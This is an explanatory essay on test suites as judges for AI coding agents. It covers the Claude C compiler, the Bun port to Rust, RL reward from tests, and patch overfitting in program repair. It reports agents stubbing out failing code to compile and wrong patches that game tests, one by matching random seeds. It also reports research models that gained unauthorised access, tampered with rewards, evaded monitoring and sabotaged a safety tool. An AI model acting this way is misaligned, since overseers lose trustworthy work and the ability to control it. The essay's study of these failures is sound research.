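Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of the main C compilers, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He calls it a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. But he thinks several design choices, including some in the code generator and parser, aim at passing tests and not at general solutions. He considers the hard-coded headers the most serious problem. Headers declare the library functions a C program can use, so a compiler that hard-codes some of them may fail on a program that needs others. Lattner expects the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite, and says its bug tracker appears to confirm this.

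Lattner based this view on reading the code and didn't measure how often the compiler fails on new programs. The Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which a writer on C gave the compiler examples of rarely used features. It handled many of them, including complex numbers and intricate rules about where a name is valid. But it often accepted programs that a C compiler should reject, such as those that do arithmetic on a struct (a bundle of several values) or declare the same name twice in one scope.

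The writer blames the training data, which is mostly code that compiles and so contains few such errors. The choice of tests may also have contributed, because SQLite and the Linux kernel don't contain these errors either. A compiler that never checks for them builds both programs as well as one that does.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collects reactions to the project, including the complaint that the model had trained on the code it was asked to reproduce. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner thinks the training data clearly included code from GCC and LLVM, the framework behind Clang. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself, but he sees nothing novel in the result. The project is therefore good evidence that tests can guide agents through a well-understood design, but weak evidence about software that nobody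 has built before.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, installs their libraries and runs their tests. Claude Code runs on Bun. Sumner first wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when to release memory. His team kept having to fix leaks and crashes, including some caused by Bun using memory it had already released. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such bugs, except in parts that the programmer marks as unsafe.

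Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, one of the languages Bun runs. Each test is a program that Bun executes, and it checks results a user could see, such as a function's return value or a server's memory use. The tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could be used to check both versions. Tests written in Zig would have needed porting too, and an agent could have made the same mistake in a test and in the code it checked.

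Sumner chose a mechanical port, which translates each file while changing its structure and behaviour as little as possible. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then determined how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started on all 1,448.

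Within two minutes, the agents were undoing one another's work with version-control commands. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands, then split about 64 agents among four copies of the code. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet. After agents reorganised it into separate packages, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

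These errors became the agents' next list of tasks. Some agents took the instruction to get the code to compile too literally and replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Next, the agents got Bun to start, then to run a single test file, then to pass batches of about 100 files. Some tests use up every available network connection or start about 10,000 processes, so Sumner limited the memory and processor time each run could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

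The last stage was CI on six combinations of operating system and processor. Within two days of the first CI run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Linux passed everything a day and a half later, and Windows was the last to pass. CI ran tests on 135 builds before all six platforms passed.

### Reviewers and the merge

At each stage, one agent wrote a change, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions and saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. They were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code had compiled, but a reviewer found that Bun would free memory while another library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again.

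Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once the entire suite passed on every platform. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests to make the suite pass. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were really running, which guards against the problem Jarmak described, where a run with no tests counts as a success. He also tried a number of commands himself.

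He treated the merge as a commitment to the new version, not as a release. Users could try a preview, and Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code.

For most of the eleven days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow that produced it instead of fixing the code by hand. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work.

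| | C compiler | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A prompt and existing compiler tests | 535,496 lines of Zig and Bun's test suite |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | Eleven days |
| Cost at API prices | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | About 1,009,000 added |
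| Cost per line | About 20 cents | About 16 cents |

### Faults that Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. The line always ran in Zig, but Rust's equivalent check is left out of the version that users install, so the call that added the file was left out too. The feature worked in the developers' debugging version but broke for some users.

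Another regression came from a placeholder size of 64, which an agent had set with a comment that someone should fill in the real value later. This limited Bun to storing about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The whole test suite had passed with the placeholder in place.

Two days after the merge, abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a bug report about a function that could leave a reference to memory Bun had already released, even when the calling code used only the supposedly safe part of Rust. A tool called Miri can detect such errors while Rust code runs, but a Hacker News commenter noted that it finds errors of this kind only if a test triggers them. Sumner says Miri now runs in CI on a growing part of Bun's code.

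The count of 19 predates the first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced fixes for 202 issues, but it is unclear how many of these came from the port. According to Sumner, the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Prisma, whose hosting service runs customers' programs on Bun, had trouble with memory leaks and with connections that didn't recover after a virtual machine paused. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who says the Rust version handled the same situations perfectly. This is one company's experience, but Prisma was checking for problems it had run into itself, so its results depend less on what Bun's tests cover.

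### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied the day after Sumner's post with *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch mistakes in a million new lines of code when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. He argues that the main way to remove bugs is to spend engineering time on them, which in his view Bun's developers hadn't done. The question is fair, though Kelley isn't neutral, since his post also describes the breakdown of relations between the two projects.

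Part of the answer is that the port was easier to test. Finding every bug in the Zig version would require tests for everything Bun should do, whereas the port mainly needed tests that showed where the new version differed from the old. A test that passed before and fails now is good evidence of a difference. The Rust compiler also rejects many of the memory bugs that the old suite had missed, without needing a test to trigger them. But neither point helps with behaviour that no test covers and the compiler doesn't check, such as the placeholder.

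Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed. Sumner says two agents reviewed every line and he compared much of the Rust with the original himself. He can't have read all of it, because a million lines in eleven days is about 3,800 lines an hour without sleep. So how reassuring the review is depends on how good the agents are at reviewing. They caught real bugs, but nobody has published how many they missed.

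AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port by pointing to Sumner's procedure, including the guide, the trial run, the reviewers and the corrections to the workflows. These steps probably reduced the number of mistakes the agents made, but they don't show how many of the remaining mistakes the test suite could find, which was Kelley's question.

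Sumner and Kelley also disagree about earlier testing. Sumner says his team was already fuzzing Bun (running it on generated inputs to look for crashes) around the clock. Kelley says the team had told Zig's developers that it wasn't fuzzing anything. A commenter on Hacker News suggests both could be true if the fuzzing started recently. Since the merge, Sumner's team has added fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes.

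### Judges that already existed

In a comment on Sumner's post, Willison (2026) describes Bun's tests as a kind of conformance suite. A conformance suite checks the behaviour that a standard or an established program requires, so it can be used to test any program meant to behave the same way. The agents therefore start with expected results that are already agreed.

Bun also uses tests from Node.js, the program it aims to replace. According to Bun, version 1.4 passes 3,743 of the Node.js test files, compared with 1,450 in version 1.2. It passes all 18 files for one database module but only 22 of 110 for the module that lets developers inspect a running program. Agents can use the failing tests as a list of work.

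Existing software can also serve as a test, even if nobody wrote it as one. Redis and the Linux kernel were useful to Carlini because they work only if the compiler gets a great many details right. GCC was even more useful because it can compile any valid C file the agents give it, which provides a reference result for that file. Using an existing program as a reference is a form of differential testing, which a later section covers.

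An existing test suite can also let old mistakes carry over. The agents copied an off-by-one error from Bun's Zig code, and it caused a problem only when the placeholder made Bun reach that part of the code. Tests can also require behavior that was an accident of the old version. One of Bun's tests required an error when a file contained tables nested 25,000 deep. The Rust version used less memory for each level and could read the file, so it failed the test.

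### How much depended on the tests

Both sets of tests took a great deal of human work. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and the agents' environment, while Sumner started with a suite that Bun's developers had built up over years. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that a team attempting such a rewrite needs an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds that Fable does best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

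The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people underrate the Bun port when they call it easy because the agents had an existing program to compare against. He thinks agents can produce and refine very complex software for anyone who can build a system to verify it. That may be right, but building such a system can be most of the work. A team with a new product has nothing like the working version of Bun that Sumner could compare against.

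Neither project tested how the same agents would have done without a good judge. The closest comparison comes from Carlini's project, when the agents moved from separate tests to the kernel. They could still tell success from failure, since the kernel either built and ran or didn't, but one result for the whole kernel gave sixteen agents no way to divide the work. They made progress again once they could use GCC to trace a failure to particular files. So the agents needed tests that could locate a fault as well as detect it, and Carlini had to notice this and build the GCC comparison himself.

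Lattner expects a harder limit for new designs, because there is no test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet. Someone could write tests for a new product's first version, but only after deciding what the product should do.

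## How do test results train the models themselves?

Carlini's and Sumner's agents used test results to revise the code they were writing, but the underlying models stayed the same. In training, developers use test results as rewards to change the model itself, usually through reinforcement learning.

### One training step

A training task often comes from a real change to an open-source project. It consists of an issue (the bug report or feature request), the project as it was before the change, the developers' own fix, and tests that check for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, describe a system that trains small models on such tasks. In its longest runs, one step works like this:

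1. The training program picks 16 tasks and starts eight containers for each, all holding the project without the fix.
2. In each container, the model reads the issue, runs commands and edits files for up to 100 turns. It doesn't get to see the tests that will decide its reward.
3. When the model submits its work, the program runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
4. From each attempt's reward, the program subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts at the same task. Researchers call the result the advantage.
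5. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Text from attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and text from attempts with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

Subtracting the average compares each attempt with the model's usual performance on that task. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides by the spread of the eight rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not which attempts score above average.

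Although the model can't see the tests during an attempt, training over thousands of attempts shifts it towards whatever the tests accept. The tests therefore count as visible under Wu and colleagues' rule, so researchers judge the trained model on tasks outside the training set, such as SWE-bench Verified.

The advantage applies to everything the model wrote during an attempt, including steps that didn't help. Liu and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a model repeatedly on the same 160 tasks. With two publicly available training setups, the pass rate climbed to about 70% and then became unstable. In one of them, the software around the model returned a hint after a malformed command and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then passed, training reinforced the malformed command along with the fix. The researchers changed the rule so that an attempt with an invalid command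 received no reward, even if its patch was good. This change and several technical repairs raised the pass rate to about 96%.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose two of the eight attempts fix a bug correctly, one is wrong but passes because the tests miss its mistake, and five fail. The three passing attempts get a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.375. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.375, or +0.625, and each failing attempt gets −0.375, so training reinforces the wrong patch as strongly as each correct one.

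| Attempts | Advantage with the original tests | Advantage after adding a test that rejects the wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +0.625 each | +0.75 each |
| One wrong, but accepted by the original tests | +0.625 | −0.25 |
| Five that fail the original tests | −0.375 each | −0.25 each |

The added test turns the wrong patch's advantage negative. It also increases the advantage of the correct patches, because passing is now rarer.

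Loose tests can do more harm on hard tasks. If the model can't yet fix the bug and only the wrong attempt passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the wrong patch gets an advantage of +0.875, while no correct attempt is rewarded. If the model later takes the wrong approach in all eight attempts, every advantage is zero and this task no longer corrects it. Tests that are too strict make good fixes less likely, because a correct patch that fails them gets a negative advantage.

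A single training step changes the model very little. The effect of rewarding wrong patches that pass the tests probably depends largely on whether those patches have something in common. Unrelated mistakes in different projects may not reinforce any consistent behavior, but special-casing the test inputs can earn a reward in almost any project.

### How many training tasks reward wrong code?

The standard check on a training task is that its tests fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' fix. Liu and colleagues applied it to 21,099 tasks from three public collections, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and 17,861 passed. But this check doesn't run the tests on any wrong fixes. The developers who wrote the tests usually already had the right fix and wanted to keep it working, so they had little reason to consider which wrong fixes the tests should reject.

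The researchers then gave each task to an agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B, along with the developers' fix and the tests. The agent wrote alternative patches and ran the training tests on them. In 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks, or 30%, a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone earned full reward. In another 4,028, the tests were too strict or checked something other than what the issue described. In 926, the developers' fix didn't resolve the issue at all. Only 7,500 tasks passed the audit, and the agent first had to rewrite the issue in 1,233 of those to include what the tests required.

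Running the tests shows that a patch passes, but the agent judged whether the patch was wrong, so the 30% is a model's estimate and another model might have judged differently. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a small independent check in which a model tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 20 R2E-Gym tasks. Of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result, between two and four (13% to 25%) accepted a wrong patch. This is roughly in line with the larger audit, though 16 tasks are too few to settle much. The rate also depends on which model writes the patches. On a set of evaluation tasks, a newer Claude model found wrong patches that passed for more than twice as many tasks as an older one.

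Weak tests harm training only when a model submits a wrong patch and the tests accept it. Rajan measured how often this happened in the public training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained to imitate recorded attempts that passed the tests, which is a simpler method than reinforcement learning. Rajan ran 873 of the recorded patches and their reference fixes on the same inputs, which a model had chosen. In 169 cases (19.4%), the patch gave a different result from the reference fix in a situation the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A model that reviewed the cases judged 60 patches wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of them and marked 32 more as wrong, so the plausible range is about 6% to 11%, though no human checked the labels.

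The same method gave 5.4% for recorded attempts from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, a collection from NVIDIA. Some of the wrong patches contained ordinary mistakes, such as setting a cookie for every subdomain when the option was meant to prevent that. Others exploited the tests. One checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table. In two of the nine wrong patches from Open-SWE-Traces, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change, so a patch could earn full reward without addressing the issue.

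Wrong patches that earned a reward are thus much rarer in this data than tasks that would accept one. Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap, because rewarding a wrong patch that passes a loose test makes similar patches more common. This may be why developers keep finding flaws after training has begun. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of one model's training, describes audits of all the environments (the tasks with their containers and scoring programs) before the run. The developers still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training. Some tasks had empty problem statements. Others leaked the answer, a problem Liu and colleagues also found, which a later section covers.

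Anthropic has had similar trouble. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to ITmedia's Japanese news report on that post, *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 because the model showed signs of exploiting its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. It found exploitable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments in use.

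### What stricter tests do to the trained model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether loose tests make the trained model worse. They took the 5,351 tasks with loose tests and added checks that rejected the wrong patches but still accepted the developers' fix. Each new check had to follow from the issue or from the program's established behaviour, so that the tests wouldn't require incidental details of a particular fix. They succeeded for 4,909 tasks and used 4,889 of them to train two copies of the model Qwen3.5-4B, one with the original tests and the other with the strengthened tests.

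The copy trained on the strengthened tests outscored the other copy on SWE-bench Verified at every step where the researchers compared them. It scored 59.1% at step 200, while the other copy's best score through step 350 was 55.5%.

Anyone judging by the training figures alone would have chosen the worse model, the one trained with the original tests. Liu and colleagues counted a task as mastered, and stopped using it, once all eight attempts passed. By step 250, the model trained with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the strengthened tests. The researchers treat the gap, about 580 tasks, as an estimate of how much of the mastery was false. Some of the gap could also come from correct patches that the strengthened tests rejected, but if that had happened often, the second model's better benchmark score would be hard to explain.

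The size of the benefit is uncertain. A difference of 3.6 points is about 17 of the 483 benchmark problems. Most comparisons in the paper use only one training run (one random seed) per condition, and two runs with the same settings can produce somewhat different results by chance. The experiment is still unusually well controlled, because the tasks were identical and only the tests differed.

A second experiment compared the 7,500 tasks that survived the audit with 7,500 that had passed the standard check but failed the audit. The surviving tasks again produced the better model at all five steps compared. This time the better model also mastered more of its tasks, 35.3% against 23.8%. That makes sense if many of the rejected tasks were nearly impossible to pass, for instance because the issue didn't mention something the tests required. A high share of mastered tasks can therefore mean either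 that the tasks are fair or that the tests are loose.

Qwen3.5-4B learned even from loose tests. Trained with the repaired procedure but on the original issues and tests of R2E-Gym, it went from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The final run, on the 7,500 audited tasks, reached 65.0%, so most of the improvement was possible without repairing the tests. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, both trained models scored 38.3%, and on the second version the one trained without audited data was slightly ahead, at 60.5% against 59.7%. The two runs also differed in the number of tasks and some settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the audit.

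Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *EvolveCoder* that stronger tests helped on short Python programming problems. They had eight models each write eight solutions to every problem. Another model then saw five of those solutions and their test results, and wrote new tests. Some targeted cases the existing tests had missed. Others had to pass at least one of the solutions and fail at least one. This matters for training because a test that gives every attempt the same result doesn't show which attempt was better.

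After three rounds, the average problem had 35 tests instead of 11, and the chance that a single solution passed them all had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3-4B on the tests from each round:

| Tests used in training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8 |
| Initial tests | 46.6 |
| After round 1 | 47.2 |
| After round 2 | 48.5 |
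| After round 3 | 49.0 |

The stronger tests may not account for the whole gain, because the number of problems also rose, from 18,803 to 21,642. Ruan and colleagues don't guarantee that the tests are right. They discarded any test that fewer than 10% of the solutions passed, assuming it was probably wrong. This would also remove a correct test of a requirement that most models overlook.

Better tests don't always make a measurable difference. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which training with leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. When a model can solve an exercise in a few lines, a wrong solution that passes the tests may rarely be easier to find than the right one.

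### Forgetting that the reward didn't show

In the long training run on audited tasks, Qwen3.5-4B reached its best score on SWE-bench Verified at step 250, then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps while the training reward barely changed. Liu and colleagues had stopped testing the model on tasks it had mastered, and their reward figure counted each of those tasks as passed from then on.

The researchers retested a sample of the retired tasks. At step 350, the smaller model still passed about 95% of attempts, so it had mastered them. By step 500, it passed about 85%. This regression did not appear in the training figures because nobody was rerunning the old tests. The larger Qwen3.5-9B passed about 97% both times. The researchers hypothesize that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep what it had learned while it worked on harder tasks.

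### Habits that spread beyond the tests

AI researchers call the exploitation of a flawed reward "reward hacking". When tests supply the reward, this means exploiting flaws in the tests. A model that learns to do this could simply become worse at programming. More seriously, it could learn something broader, such as that a high score matters more than what people asked for.

Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. As expected, the model learned to exploit them. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it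 to help code their safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

Anthropic then tried to correct the model with further training based on human ratings, but this only partly worked. The model behaved well in conversation but not in programming work. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have missed the problem.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) described a larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated evaluations, the resulting model attacked computer systems it had no permission to access, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring, all to get a better score. Its written reasoning often mentioned the grader. Before this training, the model never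 carried out such attacks.

The misconduct was narrower than in the 2025 study. When there was no obvious grader, or when misconduct would not score well, the model seemed to behave normally, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that Anthropic could get the model to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and showing it the grader. The extent of the misconduct therefore depends on whether the model thinks its task is graded, and ordinary evaluations of its behaviour gave little warning of this.

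In both experiments, the researchers set out to produce exploitation. They gave the first model hints and trained the second on environments chosen for their flaws, whereas Anthropic's review found problems of any kind in just over a tenth of its environments. Qi and colleagues consider their model a plausible stand-in for what normal training might produce if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent exploitation. They don't show how much exploitation causes the change, and a model that encounters it only occasionally might behave quite differently. Production environments can also use graders other than software tests, so the result concerns automatic scoring in general.

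It is also unclear how far the experiment explains real incidents. Qi and colleagues tentatively call exploitation in training a plausible risk factor for recent unauthorised attacks by AI models. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents involving Claude.

Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results:

- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on examples of reward hacking, gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation. A pattern of internal activity associated with toxic personas did become stronger, which the paper treats as a possible early warning.
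- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learn exploitation through reinforcement learning. They learned it very slowly, if at all, unless a prompt told them to look for exploits.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a small public testbed in which even weak models learned to exploit the reward and carried the habit over to unfamiliar kinds of task. The paper traces the habit to examples the models had imitated before reinforcement learning began.

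These results are easier to reconcile if a model has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. In the eight-attempt example, a shortcut that appears in none of the attempts earns no reward, so training doesn't make it more likely. Hints, a stronger model or a few examples to imitate make finding an exploit easier. If this is right, the wrong patches that Rajan found in imitation data could matter more than their small share suggests, because a later round of reinforcement learning could strengthen what the model learned from them.

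### Telling the model that exploitation is allowed

Anthropic's 2025 study also varied the instructions the model saw during training, with some versions strictly warning against exploiting the reward and others explicitly allowing it. The Decoder reports that the warnings led to much more misconduct elsewhere, while permission greatly reduced it. Researchers call giving this permission "inoculation prompting", and Anthropic said it already used the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for exploits it fails to detect.

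The proposed explanation is that the instructions change what the model learns from the same behaviour. If the instructions forbid exploiting the tests but the tests reward it anyway, training reinforces rule-breaking, which could extend to lying or sabotage in other situations. This is less likely if the instructions allow the exploit, because training then reinforces something the model was told it could do.

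Even with permission, a wrong patch that passes still gets +0.625, so the model may still become a worse programmer. *Steering RL training*, which compares several countermeasures, found that permission gave only modest protection against the model learning to exploit the reward. The results varied greatly between runs, and the model's coding performance could suffer.

How a developer gives permission to reward hack may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to build that permission into a model's general beliefs by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that exploiting the tests was rewarded. The documents failed to prevent the wider misconduct. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, which came from an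 instruction attached to each task rather than from documents the model read earlier.

A monitor can also check for exploitation and take away the reward. *Steering RL training* found that penalising suspicious attempts worked better than leaving them out of training. But when the monitor was less accurate, penalties did more damage to the model's coding, presumably because some of the penalised attempts were legitimate. In some runs, the model also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

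## Why does a longer search turn up more wrong code that passes?

When a coding agent fails to fix a bug, the easiest response is to let it try again until something passes the tests. Each new attempt adds a chance of getting correct code, but also a chance that wrong code will pass, which is the more likely outcome on some tasks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability p, is wrong but passes the tests with probability w, and otherwise fails them. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p − w)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p − w)^N. The first attempt to pass is wrong with probability w/(p + w).

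Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing correct code (p = 0.05) and a 2% chance of producing wrong code that passes the tests (w = 0.02). After fifty attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one has passed. Five in seven passing programs are correct, so the search ends with correct code about 70% of the time and with wrong code that passes about 28% of the time.

The share of wrong code among passing programs is two in seven however long the search runs. A longer search on this one task therefore makes the accepted program neither more nor less trustworthy, and the chance of ending up with correct code never exceeds 71%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same result for a system that makes all N attempts and then picks at random among those that passed. Its formula also covers tests that reject correct code. If the tests reject half the correct attempts,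 p falls to 0.025 while w stays at 0.02, and the limit drops from 71% to 56%.

If the agent can't solve a task, so that p = 0, and w = 0.01, then after five attempts the search has probably found nothing that passes, and the developer knows that the bug is still there. After a hundred attempts, there is a 63% chance that the search has accepted wrong code.

### Easy tasks finish first

Real workloads mix tasks like these two. Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks, 50 solvable (p = 0.05, w = 0.02) and 50 unsolvable (p = 0, w = 0.01), and stops each task as soon as its code passes. The table gives the expected results.

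| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with correct code accepted | Tasks with wrong code accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted | Share of accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 96 | 63% |
| 10 | 18 | 12 | 69 | 60% |
| 50 | 35 | 34 | 32 | 51% |
| 100 | 36 | 46 | 18 | 44% |
| 500 | 36 | 64 | 0 | 36% |

Going from 50 attempts to 100 adds about one correct program and twelve wrong ones that pass the tests. By the fiftieth attempt, the agent has finished nearly all the tasks it can solve, so most of the programs that pass after that are for tasks it can't solve.

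Someone who counted only passing tasks would see steady improvement, from 4 to almost 100. Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is 18 attempts per task. If it does three times as much harm, the best limit is zero, because attempts do more harm than good even on the solvable tasks.

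Real benchmarks contain tasks that most systems can't solve. Iyengar found that, of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of 175 systems and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of them. When problems vary this much in difficulty, forecasts based on the average solve rate are also too optimistic. In Iyengar's mathematics data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

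### What feedback does to the odds

So far, each attempt has started from scratch, but a coding agent usually reads the failure message and revises its program, which can change both p and w. If feedback doubles both, the search finishes sooner but the share of accepted programs that are wrong stays the same. If it raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 and w from 0.02 to 0.10, half of the accepted programs are wrong.

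Feedback can raise w because a failure message often includes the expected answer. In the median example, a message with the expected value, 2, also gives the agent an entry for a lookup table, which it can use to pass the test without understanding the task. On a task the agent can't solve, feedback therefore leaves p at zero and raises only w.

An agent can produce wrong code that passes without intending to cheat. It may fix one failing example at a time and stop when the last one passes. Its program then fits those examples but hasn't been checked on any others. Successive revisions also share any misunderstanding the agent started with, so a hundred revisions may try a much narrower range of solutions than a hundred fresh attempts.

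### Automated repair before language models

Researchers met this problem in program repair years before coding agents existed. GenProg, which made random edits and kept the variants that passed more tests, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs.

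Much of the difference came from faulty test scripts. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the tests GenProg had used. Some scripts checked only that the program exited with status zero, regardless of what it printed. Wu and colleagues also describe how the tests for the PHP interpreter, one of the programs under repair, used the patched interpreter to help check its own results.

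That left 18 bugs with patches that really passed, and most of these patches only removed part of the program. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to a single change that deleted code or made the program return or exit early. If a feature causes a crash and no test needs the feature, deleting it lets the program pass the tests. Some patches also removed security checks or introduced new vulnerabilities.

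Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, to show how little the search was contributing. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, more than GenProg in both cases.

They then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. This time it produced no patches, because the new tests brought w close to zero and p had been close to zero all along. A later tool could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's edits could have produced only three of those patches. GenProg's scoring also did little to guide the search. Most of the buggy programs failed only one test, so a variant either passed that test or scored no better than the original.

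Two of Qi's co-authors, Long and Rinard, were developing rival repair tools. But the team published its analyses and the new tests, so other researchers could check each verdict.

In the experiments with students' programs described earlier, Smith and colleagues found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. The tools still did no worse than the students. Wu and colleagues report that test suites that covered more of the program led to better results on held-out tests, but that trimming patches to the smallest change that still passed did not eliminate overfitting.

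Tools that make random edits can overfit, and Lo and Le Goues also found overfitting in semantics-based repair, which analyses the program's logic to work out what a fix must do.

### A larger search that found fewer fixes

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted how many correct and wrong patches such a search encounters. They tested their tools SPR and Prophet on 69 real bugs from eight programs. Both tools draw candidate patches from the same search space, which is the set of all patches they could generate, but try them in a different order. Long and Rinard varied the size of this space in 16 ways by letting the tools change more parts of the program or make more kinds of change, and gave each search 12 hours.

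For 45 of the bugs, no version of the search space contained a correct patch. For the other 24, wrong patches that passed were far more common than correct ones. With the standard search space, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for bugs outside PHP, and seven were correct. For PHP bugs, it found 285, and 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program had. For three PHP bugs, every patch that passed was correct.

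When they enlarged the search space, it contained correct patches for more bugs, but Prophet found fewer of them. Adding up the paper's results for all eight programs gives:

| Prophet's search | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the space | 19 | 24 |
| A correct patch was the first to pass | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

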